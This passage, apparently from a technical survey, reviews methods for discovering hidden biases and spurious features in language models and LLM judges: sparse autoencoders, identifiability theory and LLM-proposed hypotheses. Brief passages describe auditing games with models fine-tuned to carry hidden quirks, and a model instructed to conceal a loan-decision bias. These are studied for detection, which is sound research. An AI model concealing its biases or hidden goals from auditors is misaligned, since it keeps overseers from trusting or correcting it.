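Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining 32 features. Two apply principal component analysis or an SAE to the differences between responses. A third trains an SAE with 128 features and uses Lasso to select the 32 that best predict the judge's choices. The two supervised methods first train a small neural network to predict those choices, then apply principal component analysis or an SAE to a layer of that network. The table gives a range where the number of interpretable features depends on the judge.

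| Method | Interpretable features | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised, SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE's features are much more interpretable than principal components and predict almost as well. A principal component's name would have to explain its value on every pair, whereas an SAE feature is zero for most pairs. Movva and colleagues found a similar result across their seven datasets, with an average of 19.6 interpretable features for the SAE and 4.9 for principal components.

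The supervised methods predict far better, but hardly any of their features can be named. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the judges' choices depend on the embeddings in a nonlinear way, which a weighted sum of features can't capture. The supervised network may also predict better because it receives the embedding of the prompt, which the other methods ignore. Wedgwood and colleagues also don't say whether the network and the final regression use the same split into training and test pairs. If they don't, the network had already learned the answers to some of the test pairs.

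An AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the readable features miss most of what determines the judges' choices. The AUC also overstates how well these features predict the choices, because the regression uses all 32 features, including the 14 without a reliable name.

The names that pass may also fit loosely, because the tests require only a statistically significant match. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which uses 300 pairs per name, a correlation of about 0.18 between the name and the activation is enough to pass. The reported changes in win rate are calculated from the activations, not the names, so a statement such as "people prefer flexibility" may poorly describe the pattern that was measured. HypotheSAEs avoids this problem by applying the names to new texts and checking that they still predict the outcome.

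### The features describe the text

The features in all three studies come from a separate embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which plays no part in the judges' decisions. A feature that predicts Claude's choices therefore describes the texts Claude chose. The prediction doesn't show that Claude represents the feature internally, let alone relies on it.

The method also can't find a feature that the embeddings leave out. Position is the clearest example, because the order of two responses isn't a property of either text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2% of the time, although the order was random. Wedgwood and colleagues found this bias by counting choices, and none of the 32 features could have revealed it.

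*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the SAE into the reward model, so the SAE's features are part of the model that produces the score. This requires an open model.

A feature may also predict choices because it correlates with something nobody measured. In Community Alignment, one of the human preference datasets, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked.

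Such an effect can be large. Suppose a judge chooses only by relevance, and in each of 100 pairs exactly one response mentions sustainability. In 60 pairs, the response that mentions it is off topic and loses. In the other 40, both responses are relevant, and the one that mentions sustainability wins half the time. It therefore wins only 20 of the 100 pairs, even though the judge ignores sustainability.

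Randomly assigning whole texts doesn't isolate the effect of a single feature. Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so the choice of headline caused the differences in clicks. But a headline that mentions shock may also be more specific or more personal than its rival, and the experiment can't show which of these features affected clicks.

Researchers can control for other features in the regression, as they already do for length. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) control for a small set of SAE features, selected to capture the confounding information in a text. In standard tests, where the hidden confounder is a single yes-or-no property, this gave less biased estimates than other representations of the text. They also built a more realistic test with several properties at once,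 and conclude that existing methods need more investigation in that setting. Relevance to a prompt seems closer to this harder case, especially if the features come from the responses alone.

### Better at discovery than at acting on known concepts

Some searches use SAEs, even though SAEs did poorly in many earlier comparisons with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that those comparisons tested the wrong thing. In detection and steering, someone names a concept in advance and uses a method to recognise or produce it. SAEs have no natural advantage at these tasks. An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so they can't contain more information about the concept than the activations do. For steering, a prompt works well because developers train models to follow instructions.

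An SAE routinely produces a list of concepts nobody has thought of, which neither a prompt nor a classifier for a known concept can do. Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. If an SAE feature fires on only some of the texts that contain a concept, a detector based on it will miss the rest. But a researcher who uses the same feature to form a hypothesis can test the hypothesis on new data and drop it if it fails.

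The argument is persuasive, although HypotheSAEs, one of its two main examples of success, is by the same five authors. A comparison in *What's In My Human Feedback?* also supports the argument. Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model propose principles to explain people's choices, produced 28 significant features out of 50, compared with 43 for the SAE. The language model's proposals tended to be general, such as answering the question directly, and missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses.

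The distinction may be less sharp than the 2025 title of Peng and colleagues' paper suggests. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that better names make SAEs much more competitive at steering, and Peng and colleagues changed their title in the 2026 version, dropping the advice against acting on known concepts.

Testing hypotheses afterwards removes false discoveries but can't recover a concept that the SAE never learned, and SAEs are more likely to miss rare concepts. An SAE with more features can learn more concepts. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment, the number that were distinct and interpretable rose from 24 to 72. The larger SAEs didn't predict people's choices any better across the seven datasets, but a feature that occurs in few pairs can determine the choice in those pairs while barely changing the overall AUC. A larger search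 of the same responses would therefore probably find many more features than the 18 that Wedgwood and colleagues found.

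## Recovering the concepts behind a behaviour by assuming sparse causes

A larger SAE can learn more features, but they aren't guaranteed to be the right ones. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that retraining the same SAE on the same activations with a different random seed can extract very different concepts. If one run gives a feature for gender and the next gives a blend of gender and occupation, we can't tell from the activations alone which is correct. The most theoretical of the four approaches adds assumptions that make the hidden factors *identifiable*, meaning that only one answer fits, apart from harmless changes such as order and scale.

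### Why data alone can't fix the concepts

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model tends to answer yes for high-paid occupations such as lawyer and no for low-paid ones such as painter. For occupations in between, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men than for women. Two concepts, gender and occupation, therefore explain the answers. The probability of "yes" falls into four ranges, which Goyal and colleagues treat as four classes of behaviour.

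For example, let g be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let o be 1, 0 or −1 for high, medium or low pay. Each class gets a score, and the class with the highest score determines the behaviour. Someone who had never thought of gender or occupation could describe the same people with two other numbers, u = o + g and v = o − g, and get the same scores.

| Class | Score from g and o | Same score from u and v |
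|---|---|---|
| High pay | 3o | 1.5u + 1.5v |
| Medium pay, man | 2g | u − v |
| Medium pay, woman | −2g | v − u |
| Low pay | −3o | −1.5u − 1.5v |

A male lawyer has g = 1 and o = 1, so his scores are 3, 2, −2 and −3. The last column gives the same four numbers when u = 2 and v = 0.

Apart from scale, u and v are the gender and occupation axes turned by 45 degrees. The same thing works for any rotation R. If one rotates the factors z and the weights w together, every score stays the same:

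(Rw) · (Rz) = w · z.

More data on the model's answers can't separate the two descriptions, although only one of them has an axis that means gender.

Assuming that the factors are statistically independent solves the problem only in special cases. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, independence is enough if the factors combine linearly and don't follow a normal distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not enough if the factors can combine in arbitrary nonlinear ways. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height and this percentile could be the two factors behind data on height and weight. But the factors could also be weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight, or one could start from some mixture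 of height and weight and take a percentile in the same way. Each starting point gives a different pair of independent factors that fits the data perfectly.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

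### Pairs of behaviours that differ in one concept

Goyal and colleagues respond by adding an assumption about behaviour, namely that some pairs of behaviour classes differ by a change in one concept only. Their definition uses swaps. Take an example from class k and an example from class l, and replace the value of one factor in the first with its value in the second, leaving the other factors alone. A factor is a *causal differentiating concept* between k and l if it meets two conditions:

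- It is necessary. Swapping any other single factor never changes the behaviour from k to l, whichever two examples one takes.
- It is sufficient. For at least some examples, swapping this factor does change the behaviour from k to l.

Gender is the causal differentiating concept between the two medium-pay classes, because changing an accountant from a man to a woman moves the biography from one class to the other, and no change of occupation does. Occupation is the concept for the other five pairs of classes. For example, changing a male lawyer to a male accountant moves the biography from the first class to the second, but changing him to a female lawyer leaves it in the first.

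The method rests on two assumptions. The *logit-linear* assumption gives class c the probability

p(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z),

so each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the factors, as in the table. Goyal and colleagues motivate it by the way a language model's last layer determines its next-token probabilities. The *1-sparse* assumption requires every factor to be the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes.

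A small network τ turns the language model's last hidden state h into d features, ẑ = τ(h), where d is the assumed number of concepts. Its training objective has two parts. The first is the usual loss for predicting the behaviour class,

−Σ log p̂(cᵢ | ẑᵢ),

where p̂ has the logit-linear form. Since d is small, the features have little room for anything that doesn't help to predict the behaviour. The second part looks for examples i in class k and j in class l that make

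‖ẑⱼ − ẑᵢ − δ_kl‖²

as small as possible, where δ_kl is a learned shift with only one non-zero entry. In other words, it tries to get from one class to the other by moving along a single axis. The shifts for all the pairs must together use every axis.

### From any affine map to order and scale

The first theorem concerns prediction alone. If the logit-linear assumption holds, the features that minimise the first part of the objective equal the true factors up to an affine map,

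ẑ = Az + b.

This is because two models that give the same class probabilities must also agree on the differences between class scores. In the table, subtracting the last row from the first gives 6o = 3u + 3v, and subtracting the third from the second gives 4g = 2u − 2v. Solving these equations gives u = o + g and v = o − g. Solving for d features takes d independent differences, so there must be more classes than concepts. The theorem rules out curved distortions of the true factors, but A can still be a rotation.

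According to the second theorem, adding the 1-sparse assumption and the second part of the objective leaves only the order and scale of the axes undetermined. The medium-pay classes show why the rotated axes fail. A male accountant has u = 1 and v = −1, and a female accountant has u = −1 and v = 1, so the two classes differ along both axes. They can differ along a single axis only if that axis is gender. High-paid people must also differ from medium-paid men along a single axis, and likewise from medium-paid women. A single second axis can account for both differences only if it is occupation. Stretching, flipping or reordering the axes still leaves each of these differences on a single axis.

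The argument has a gap when the factors vary continuously. Two neighbouring classes then contain pairs of examples, just on either side of their border, that differ only along u or along almost any other direction. Finding one matching pair therefore rules out very little. The published proof avoids this problem by also applying the necessary condition to the learned features, so that changing a different learned feature must never cause the same switch. But the objective has no term that enforces this, so the theorem seems to need more than the objective's two parts provide. In practice, Goyal and colleagues compare each example with only five from the other class and keep the best match. This is stricter than finding one match among all the examples, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

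### Tests with known concepts

The first tests used artificial data in which two or three hidden factors produced the observations through linear or nonlinear formulas. Goyal and colleagues built the behaviour classes to satisfy the 1-sparse assumption and set d to the true number of factors.

They score the results mainly by disentanglement, which is high if each learned feature helps to predict only one true factor. With two factors, if a share p of a feature's predictive importance belongs to one of them, its score is

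1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A feature split evenly across the factors scores 0, and a feature that represents a single factor scores 1. A 90–10 split scores only 0.53. A second measure, informativeness, is how well all the features together predict the true factors, even if individual features mix several of them.

The method's disentanglement was between 0.89 and 1.0 in all six settings. Disentanglement never exceeded 0.54 for two networks trained without the sparse shifts, one to reconstruct the data and the other to both reconstruct the data and predict the behaviour. Their informativeness was almost always perfect, so they had captured the factors but mixed them together, as expected from the rotation argument.

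To test the method on real text, Goyal and colleagues took 20,000 biographies labelled by gender and occupation, and sorted the occupations into three pay levels using US earnings statistics. They then simulated answers to the salary question from gender and pay level, following the income example. On the hidden states of three language models, the full method scored 0.91 for DistilBERT, 0.80 for Qwen-7B and 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the sparse shifts, the scores were 0.18, 0.06 and 0.05.

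These results, which concern simulated behaviour, show that the method can find gender and pay level in a model's hidden states when those two concepts alone determine the labels. They aren't evidence about how Llama itself would judge anyone's salary.

The comparison with SAEs used the same simulated labels and two sets of ready-made SAEs for Llama, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. For each size, the table gives the layer with the highest disentanglement.

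| Features | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Two features from the full method | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Two SAE features that best predict the behaviour, 32,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| The same, 128,000 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Best SAE feature for each true factor, 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The same, 128,000 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

If both features in a pair are equally pure, a score of 0.86 corresponds to a split of about 98–2, 0.76 to 96–4 and 0.49 to 89–11. The lead over the best SAE features is fairly small in terms of purity. But those features were chosen using the true factors, which someone searching for unknown concepts wouldn't know. The more realistic comparison is with the two features that best predict the behaviour, which scored only 0.08 averaged over all layers of the smaller SAEs.

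The larger difference is in informativeness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that SAE features are more specific than the concepts in the test. If one feature responds to lawyers and another to doctors, no single feature can represent "high-paid occupation". The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because they were not trained to predict this behaviour, while the full method learned from the behaviour labels.

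The method also had the advantage of labels that its training doesn't use. Goyal and colleagues chose the size and depth of τ by its disentanglement score on validation data, and calculating that score requires knowing each person's gender and pay level.

### Two axes behind refusals

The only test on a language model's own behaviour concerns refusals. Goyal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They estimated the probability of a refusal from phrases like "I am sorry", divided it into three ranges and trained the method with d = 2. They didn't tell the method which group each prompt came from.

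In the resulting plot, the three groups of prompts line up with the axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. This interpretation is plausible because harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts share topics but differ in harmfulness, while pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in topic. Without the sparse shifts, the groups still separated but differed along both axes. Results for Qwen-7B were similar.

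Goyal and colleagues conclude that the sparsity assumption suits naturally occurring data, but the plot is weak evidence for this. Any three points that don't lie on a line can be stretched and tilted so that the first and second differ only horizontally and the second and third only vertically. Prediction alone doesn't rule out any of these transformations, so the method could have produced much the same arrangement of the three groups whatever the true concepts were. A better test would add a fourth group, such as harmful prompts about everyday topics, which should land at the empty corner of the rectangle if the two axes are right.

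The names of the axes are also uncertain. The harmless and pseudo-harmful prompts come from different datasets, so the "topic" axis might partly reflect length or style. A person named the axes by looking at where familiar groups of prompts fell, which would have been harder if the kinds of prompts were unknown.

### Choices made before the search

The method doesn't need a list of suspected concepts, but the behaviour classes determine which concepts it can find. If an analyst divided the salary answers into three ranges instead of four, merging the medium-pay classes, gender would no longer distinguish any pair of classes. The method would then have no basis for recovering gender, even though gender bias is what an auditor would most want to find.

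The researchers also chose how many concepts the method returns, setting d = 2. In both the salary and the refusal examples, the classes are ranges of a single probability, so one hidden factor, the model's overall tendency to say yes or to refuse, could account for every class. The researchers knew that two was correct for the artificial data and the biographies, but they didn't know the correct number for refusals.

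The 1-sparse assumption can fail for ordinary rules. For example, a loan model might approve an application only if it has a formal tone and the applicant has a steady job. Some rejected applicants would then need only a change of tone to be approved, while others would need only a steady job. Neither concept is necessary in the sense of the definition, so neither is a causal differentiating concept between approval and rejection. Dividing the approval probability into finer ranges can help by putting applicants who lack only a steady job in a different class from those who lack only a formal tone. But if the two shortcomings lower the probability equally, these applicants remain in the same class.

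Nobody can directly check the assumption on a real model without already knowing the concepts, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify. For the refusal case, they also reused the settings that had worked best on the biographies. Locatello and colleagues had tried this kind of transfer between image datasets and found that it didn't reliably identify good models.

### Allowing several concepts to change at once

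*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in 2026) drops the behaviour classes and relaxes the one-concept condition. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between the hidden states of two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts out of five, and nobody has to know which three. The method assumes that concepts combine linearly in the hidden state, and it explains each difference with as few concept changes as possible.

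Mixed axes make the differences less sparse, because a change in gender alone is one change on the true axes but two on u and v. If the data are varied enough, the true axes therefore need the fewest changes on average. Specifically, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts must differ in the first but not the second. With three concepts, this can hold even if every pair differs in two of them, provided that all three combinations occur. With only two concepts, it still requires some pairs that differ in gender alone and some that differ in occupation alone.

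The condition also limits which concepts an SSAE can recover from a dataset. In a 2026 position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. An SSAE trained on these texts can't recover either concept separately.

The next table shows how well SSAEs recovered known concepts from Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model. The score is the average correlation between each concept and the learned feature that best matches it, so 1 is perfect. Of the three methods, only the probes learned from concept labels.

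| Data | SSAE | Ready-made SAE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts, both able to change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE has a large advantage only on simple word pairs that change one concept at a time, although it was designed not to need such pairs. On the four realistic datasets, it leads the SAE by 0.01 to 0.09, and its results on biographies varied by about 0.2 between runs. The probes did better on all four datasets, as simpler methods often do when the concept is already known.

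Another problem is that the theorem assumes the SSAE has exactly as many features as there are changing concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues couldn't know this number for real text, so they used as many features as the hidden state has dimensions. In a separate test, using more features than there were changing concepts substantially lowered the recovery score but made steering more accurate.

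Squires and Ravikumar give a general theorem for working out which alternative descriptions such assumptions rule out. A change of description remains possible only if it is compatible with both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and the assumptions about how they produce the activations. For example, a rotation is compatible with linear mixing and with independent normal distributions of equal variance, so those two assumptions can't exclude it. The theorem also applies to noisy activations and makes guarantees easier to prove, but it can't establish that a given model meets the assumptions.

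High recovery scores may also be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE, including SSAEs, on sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one concept, so disentanglement scores were high. The team then amplified the best feature for each concept value, such as past tense, and measured the effect on all the other values. For SSAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with training data in which the concepts were nearly uncorrelated, the intended effect was on average only 0.37 times the sum of the unintended ones. That sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, so a typical side effect was perhaps a third as large as the intended effect. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work, and their score of 0.86 doesn't show that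 changing the gender feature would leave the model's treatment of occupation unchanged.

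## How far discovery can go without human priors

When researchers say that a search needs no prior knowledge, they may mean that nobody has to list the suspected biases, that nobody has to label the data, or that nobody has to assume anything. Most searches work without a full list and a few work without human labels, but all rely on assumptions. Goyal and colleagues, for example, didn't need a list of suspected concepts, but they still chose the behaviour classes, the number of concepts and the sparsity assumption.

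### Lists, labels and assumptions

Sun and colleagues write that CAL identified stereotypes in BBQ "without prior knowledge", meaning that nobody gave it a list of stereotypes to look for. But CAL relies on BBQ's gold answers, which reflect earlier human decisions about which answers show a stereotype, so these labels provide part of the information that such a list would have.

UNMASK's statistical tests use labels that crowd workers had already provided, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as working without "additional human annotation". The paired test used by Arcuschin and colleagues needs no labels, because it compares two decisions by the same model. Wedgwood and colleagues don't need human labels either, because they try to predict an LLM judge's choices.

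Some assumption is always necessary because different sets of concepts can fit a model's answers equally well, as the rotation argument shows, so the answers alone can't determine which set to choose. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, presents a method that examines how a model's weights change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. A theorem guarantees that the method can approximately recover a shortcut from this change alone if certain assumptions hold. One of these assumptions fails when the shortcut and the task are naturally correlated, so the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

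The paper presents this as an advantage, because the method doesn't mistake a natural correlation for a planted one. But auditors often worry about natural correlations, such as the one between gender and occupation. For practical use, the paper suggests inspecting the main directions of change and making a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them, so a person still has to decide.

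The next table lists what each search takes from people and from language models.

| Search | From people | From a language model | Form of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Gold answers; the goal of the task | GPT-4's view of what the inputs share | A phrase that completes "X is not related to Y" |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | A yes-or-no task; a prompt that mentions protected attributes | o3's guesses about a biased person | A short phrase with two opposite edits |
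| UNMASK | Class labels; limits on frequency and precision | GPT-4o's view of which patterns the task doesn't require | One line of Python |
| BiasScope | Correct answers; seven starting biases | The teacher's idea of a cognitive bias | A name and a definition |
| SHIFT | Class labels; a decision on each feature | Nothing beyond the target model | A direction in the activations |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | The number of features | Text embeddings; GPT-5.1's names | A sparse direction in the embeddings |
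| Goyal and colleagues | Behaviour classes; the number of concepts; names for the axes | Nothing beyond the target model | An axis that separates two classes by itself |

A language model asked to propose possible biases still relies on human priors, because it learned which biases to look for from human writing. Using a model may also make those priors harder to check. Readers can look for omissions in a written list, but they can only infer o3's assumptions from the candidates it proposes.

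### When nobody knows what to look for

An older experiment on image models shows how much it helps to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what it is. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. For instance, the only hand X-rays with the tag were those from before puberty.

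They then checked which networks relied on the artifact. For an artifact planted in class j, they estimated

P(answer with the artifact = j | answer without it ≠ j),

which is the share of clean images that move into class j when someone adds the artifact. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every class and artifact. This is a test with counterfactual edits, so they knew which networks relied on the artifact before they tried to explain them.

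Heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a network's answer, worked fairly well when the user knew about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. On tagged hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81. However, heatmaps also marked the tag in networks that ignored it, so a marked tag did not show that a network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it.

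A user who doesn't know about the tag may see only clean images. On clean hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar between spurious and normal networks, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps don't reveal the problem, but the scores alone don't establish this, because the heatmaps evidently differed. The difference is hard for a user to notice because they normally have only one network to look at, and nothing on a clean image points to a tag.

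They also tested concept scores, which measure how much a network's answer depends on concepts that the user defines. The scores revealed the tag and the stripes if the user had included them among the concepts, but didn't reveal the blur. For ordinary medical concepts, the scores didn't differ significantly between networks that relied on spurious signals and normal networks.

The better evidence comes from Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group of them about possible artifacts. The table shows median ratings.

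| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps and concept scores made uninformed people slightly more cautious about the spurious model, but their rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale. Only the informed people who saw concept scores rejected it.

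In the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) gave a partial reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a classifier, in place of a human user, to tell from an explanation whether a network relies on an artifact. In theory, the loss of a good enough classifier, measured in bits, is about

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. D is 0 if the explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Their classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so they report accuracy instead.

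For each artifact, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using pictures of simple shapes. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from explanations of 70 networks in each, then tested it on the other 30. It was right 72 to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80 to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It even worked on pictures from the affected class that lacked the artifact, where its accuracy with heatmaps was 84 to 90%. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about reliance that people can't see.

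However, their classifier needed 140 example networks labeled by whether they relied on the artifact. Someone looking for an unknown artifact doesn't have these examples. The classifier may also have picked up other differences between the networks. In a toy version of the task, Cardozo and colleagues calculated that ideal explanations for artifact-free pictures from unaffected classes would not reveal whether a network relied on the artifact. With real influential images, the classifier was still right on 71 to 86% of such pictures.

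For language models, the closest successor to these experiments is the auditing game, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, then measure how much a tool helps an auditing agent find it. The results can depend heavily on how they trained the quirk, and the paper says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted quirks also helps with natural behaviour. The three families of quirks in *How to train your model organism* (2026) differed so much in how noticeable they were that the paper subtracted each family's average before comparing results. A tool's success rate may therefore depend as much on the choice of quirk as on the tool. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, including SAEs.

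### Recovering biases from a known list

Researchers often test a discovery method by counting how many known biases it finds. On BBQ, CAL recovered seven of nine types of stereotype, but it described three of them (gender, sexual orientation and religion) with a single phrase, "cultural association of a name". Few readers would think of sexual orientation from that phrase. If only types with a recognisable name of their own counted, CAL would have recovered about four of the nine.

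Stereotypes were also easier for GPT-4 to find in BBQ than they would be in ordinary text, because people wrote every BBQ question to test for one. The prompt that Sun and colleagues show for another dataset includes an example about race and crime, although they replaced any such example that would have given away the answer.

On the CivilComments data, UNMASK's ten rules found six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female", while the ten highest-scoring single words found none. This comparison probably understates how well single words work, since an identity might have appeared further down the list. UNMASK may have missed "male" and "female" for a similar reason, because it also keeps only ten rules. Gender was the bias that the search by Arcuschin and colleagues found most consistently, so what one search misses is weak evidence of what another will miss.

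Scores like these measure how well a search recovers biases that people already knew about. Suppose a model relies on 100 features, of which people have described 20. A search that finds 18 of those 20 but only four of the other 80 scores 90% against the known list, although it has found just 22% of the features. A search that finds 18 of the 20 and 60 of the other 80 also scores 90%, although it has found 78% of the features. A proposer probably finds known features at a higher rate than unknown ones, because it learned from the same literature that people use to write such lists.

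Planted biases are a useful test of discovery only if they come from outside the search. Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour loan applicants based on each of 20 features, and either to hide the bias or to state it openly. Their pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed six because its check on the model's reasoning mistook ordinary financial remarks for mentions of the feature. But the same pipeline had already found all 20 features, so the test shows only that it can confirm features that o3 is able to suggest.

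Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) addressed the memory problem more directly in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*. Their system, DiscoPER, uses a language model to propose and test patterns in wildlife observations. It recovered eight of nine patterns from published ecology research in a small dataset, and eight of twelve in a larger one. The model may have read that research during training, so they made a version of the data with five well-known patterns reversed. For example, fungi normally peak in autumn, so they moved 70% of the fungus observations to spring.

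DiscoPER's final discoveries reflected the altered data because it accepts only hypotheses that pass a test on held-out observations. But as the search went on, the model kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge, and it less and less often looked at the data before proposing one. Most of the proposals failed the test.

Reversed patterns are still fairly easy to find, because a model that predicts fungi will peak in autumn will compare the seasons and find the opposite. In the bias search, several of the gender results likewise came from candidates that o3 had named "favours male", but the test showed that the models favoured women. An incorrect guess about direction therefore does little harm. But nobody would have made the comparison if o3 hadn't proposed gender, and the reversed data don't test for that kind of omission.

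### What the proposer leaves out

To cover biases the proposer misses, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest asking domain experts for more candidates. They narrow the search further by asking about a biased human in their prompt, because some of a model's shortcuts have no human counterpart. Examples include favouring triple spaces between words, as the reward model studied by Wang and colleagues did, and reacting to "for" and "near", two of the words that stood out in SNLI.

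The prompt also requires each candidate to be a short, general feature with two opposite values, such as "formal" and "casual", and one edit towards each value. Another model then discarded the 42% of candidates whose edits changed too much besides the feature itself. This makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but a model may well rely on features that are difficult to change in isolation.

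UNMASK's rules have the opposite problem, since they can count words exactly but can't describe meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava state that their pipeline can't find shortcuts based on style or topic, because nobody can write them as fixed rules over the text. It could test for a list of informal words, but it couldn't find "formal tone" itself.

The same pipeline can find different features each time it runs. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. All five runs found a gender bias, four found biases for proficient English and for formal tone, and only two found a bias for minority ethnicity. No two runs found opposite directions for the same bias, which suggests that the results differed mostly because some runs missed real biases, rather than because some reported false ones.

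Repeating the search therefore helps. If one run finds a feature with probability p, the probability that at least one of k runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

assuming that the runs are independent. For minority ethnicity, two finds in five runs suggest a p of roughly 0.4. A single run would then miss the bias 60% of the time, and five runs would all miss it 8% of the time. But if o3 never proposes a feature, p is zero and more runs make no difference.

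A different proposer might have different gaps. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stages on the same MNLI examples, replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The run took about half an hour and cost around $3. Nine of GPT-4o's ten final rules were among the new model's 597 candidates, and Qwen3-32B judged that eight of the ten final rules matched. The new list left out two of the rules that compare or combine the premise and the hypothesis, which a search for single words can't find.

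This agreement supports the rules that both models found, but it doesn't show that few others remain to be found. If the two lists were independent random samples of ten from a pool of N equally likely features, their expected overlap would be 100/N. An overlap of eight would then imply a pool of only about 12, so the two searches together would have found nearly everything. But the lists weren't independent, because both models learned from similar text and both sets of candidates went through the same statistical tests. If both models overlook the same features, the overlap rises and the estimate of N becomes too low.

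### Proposers that look for confirmation

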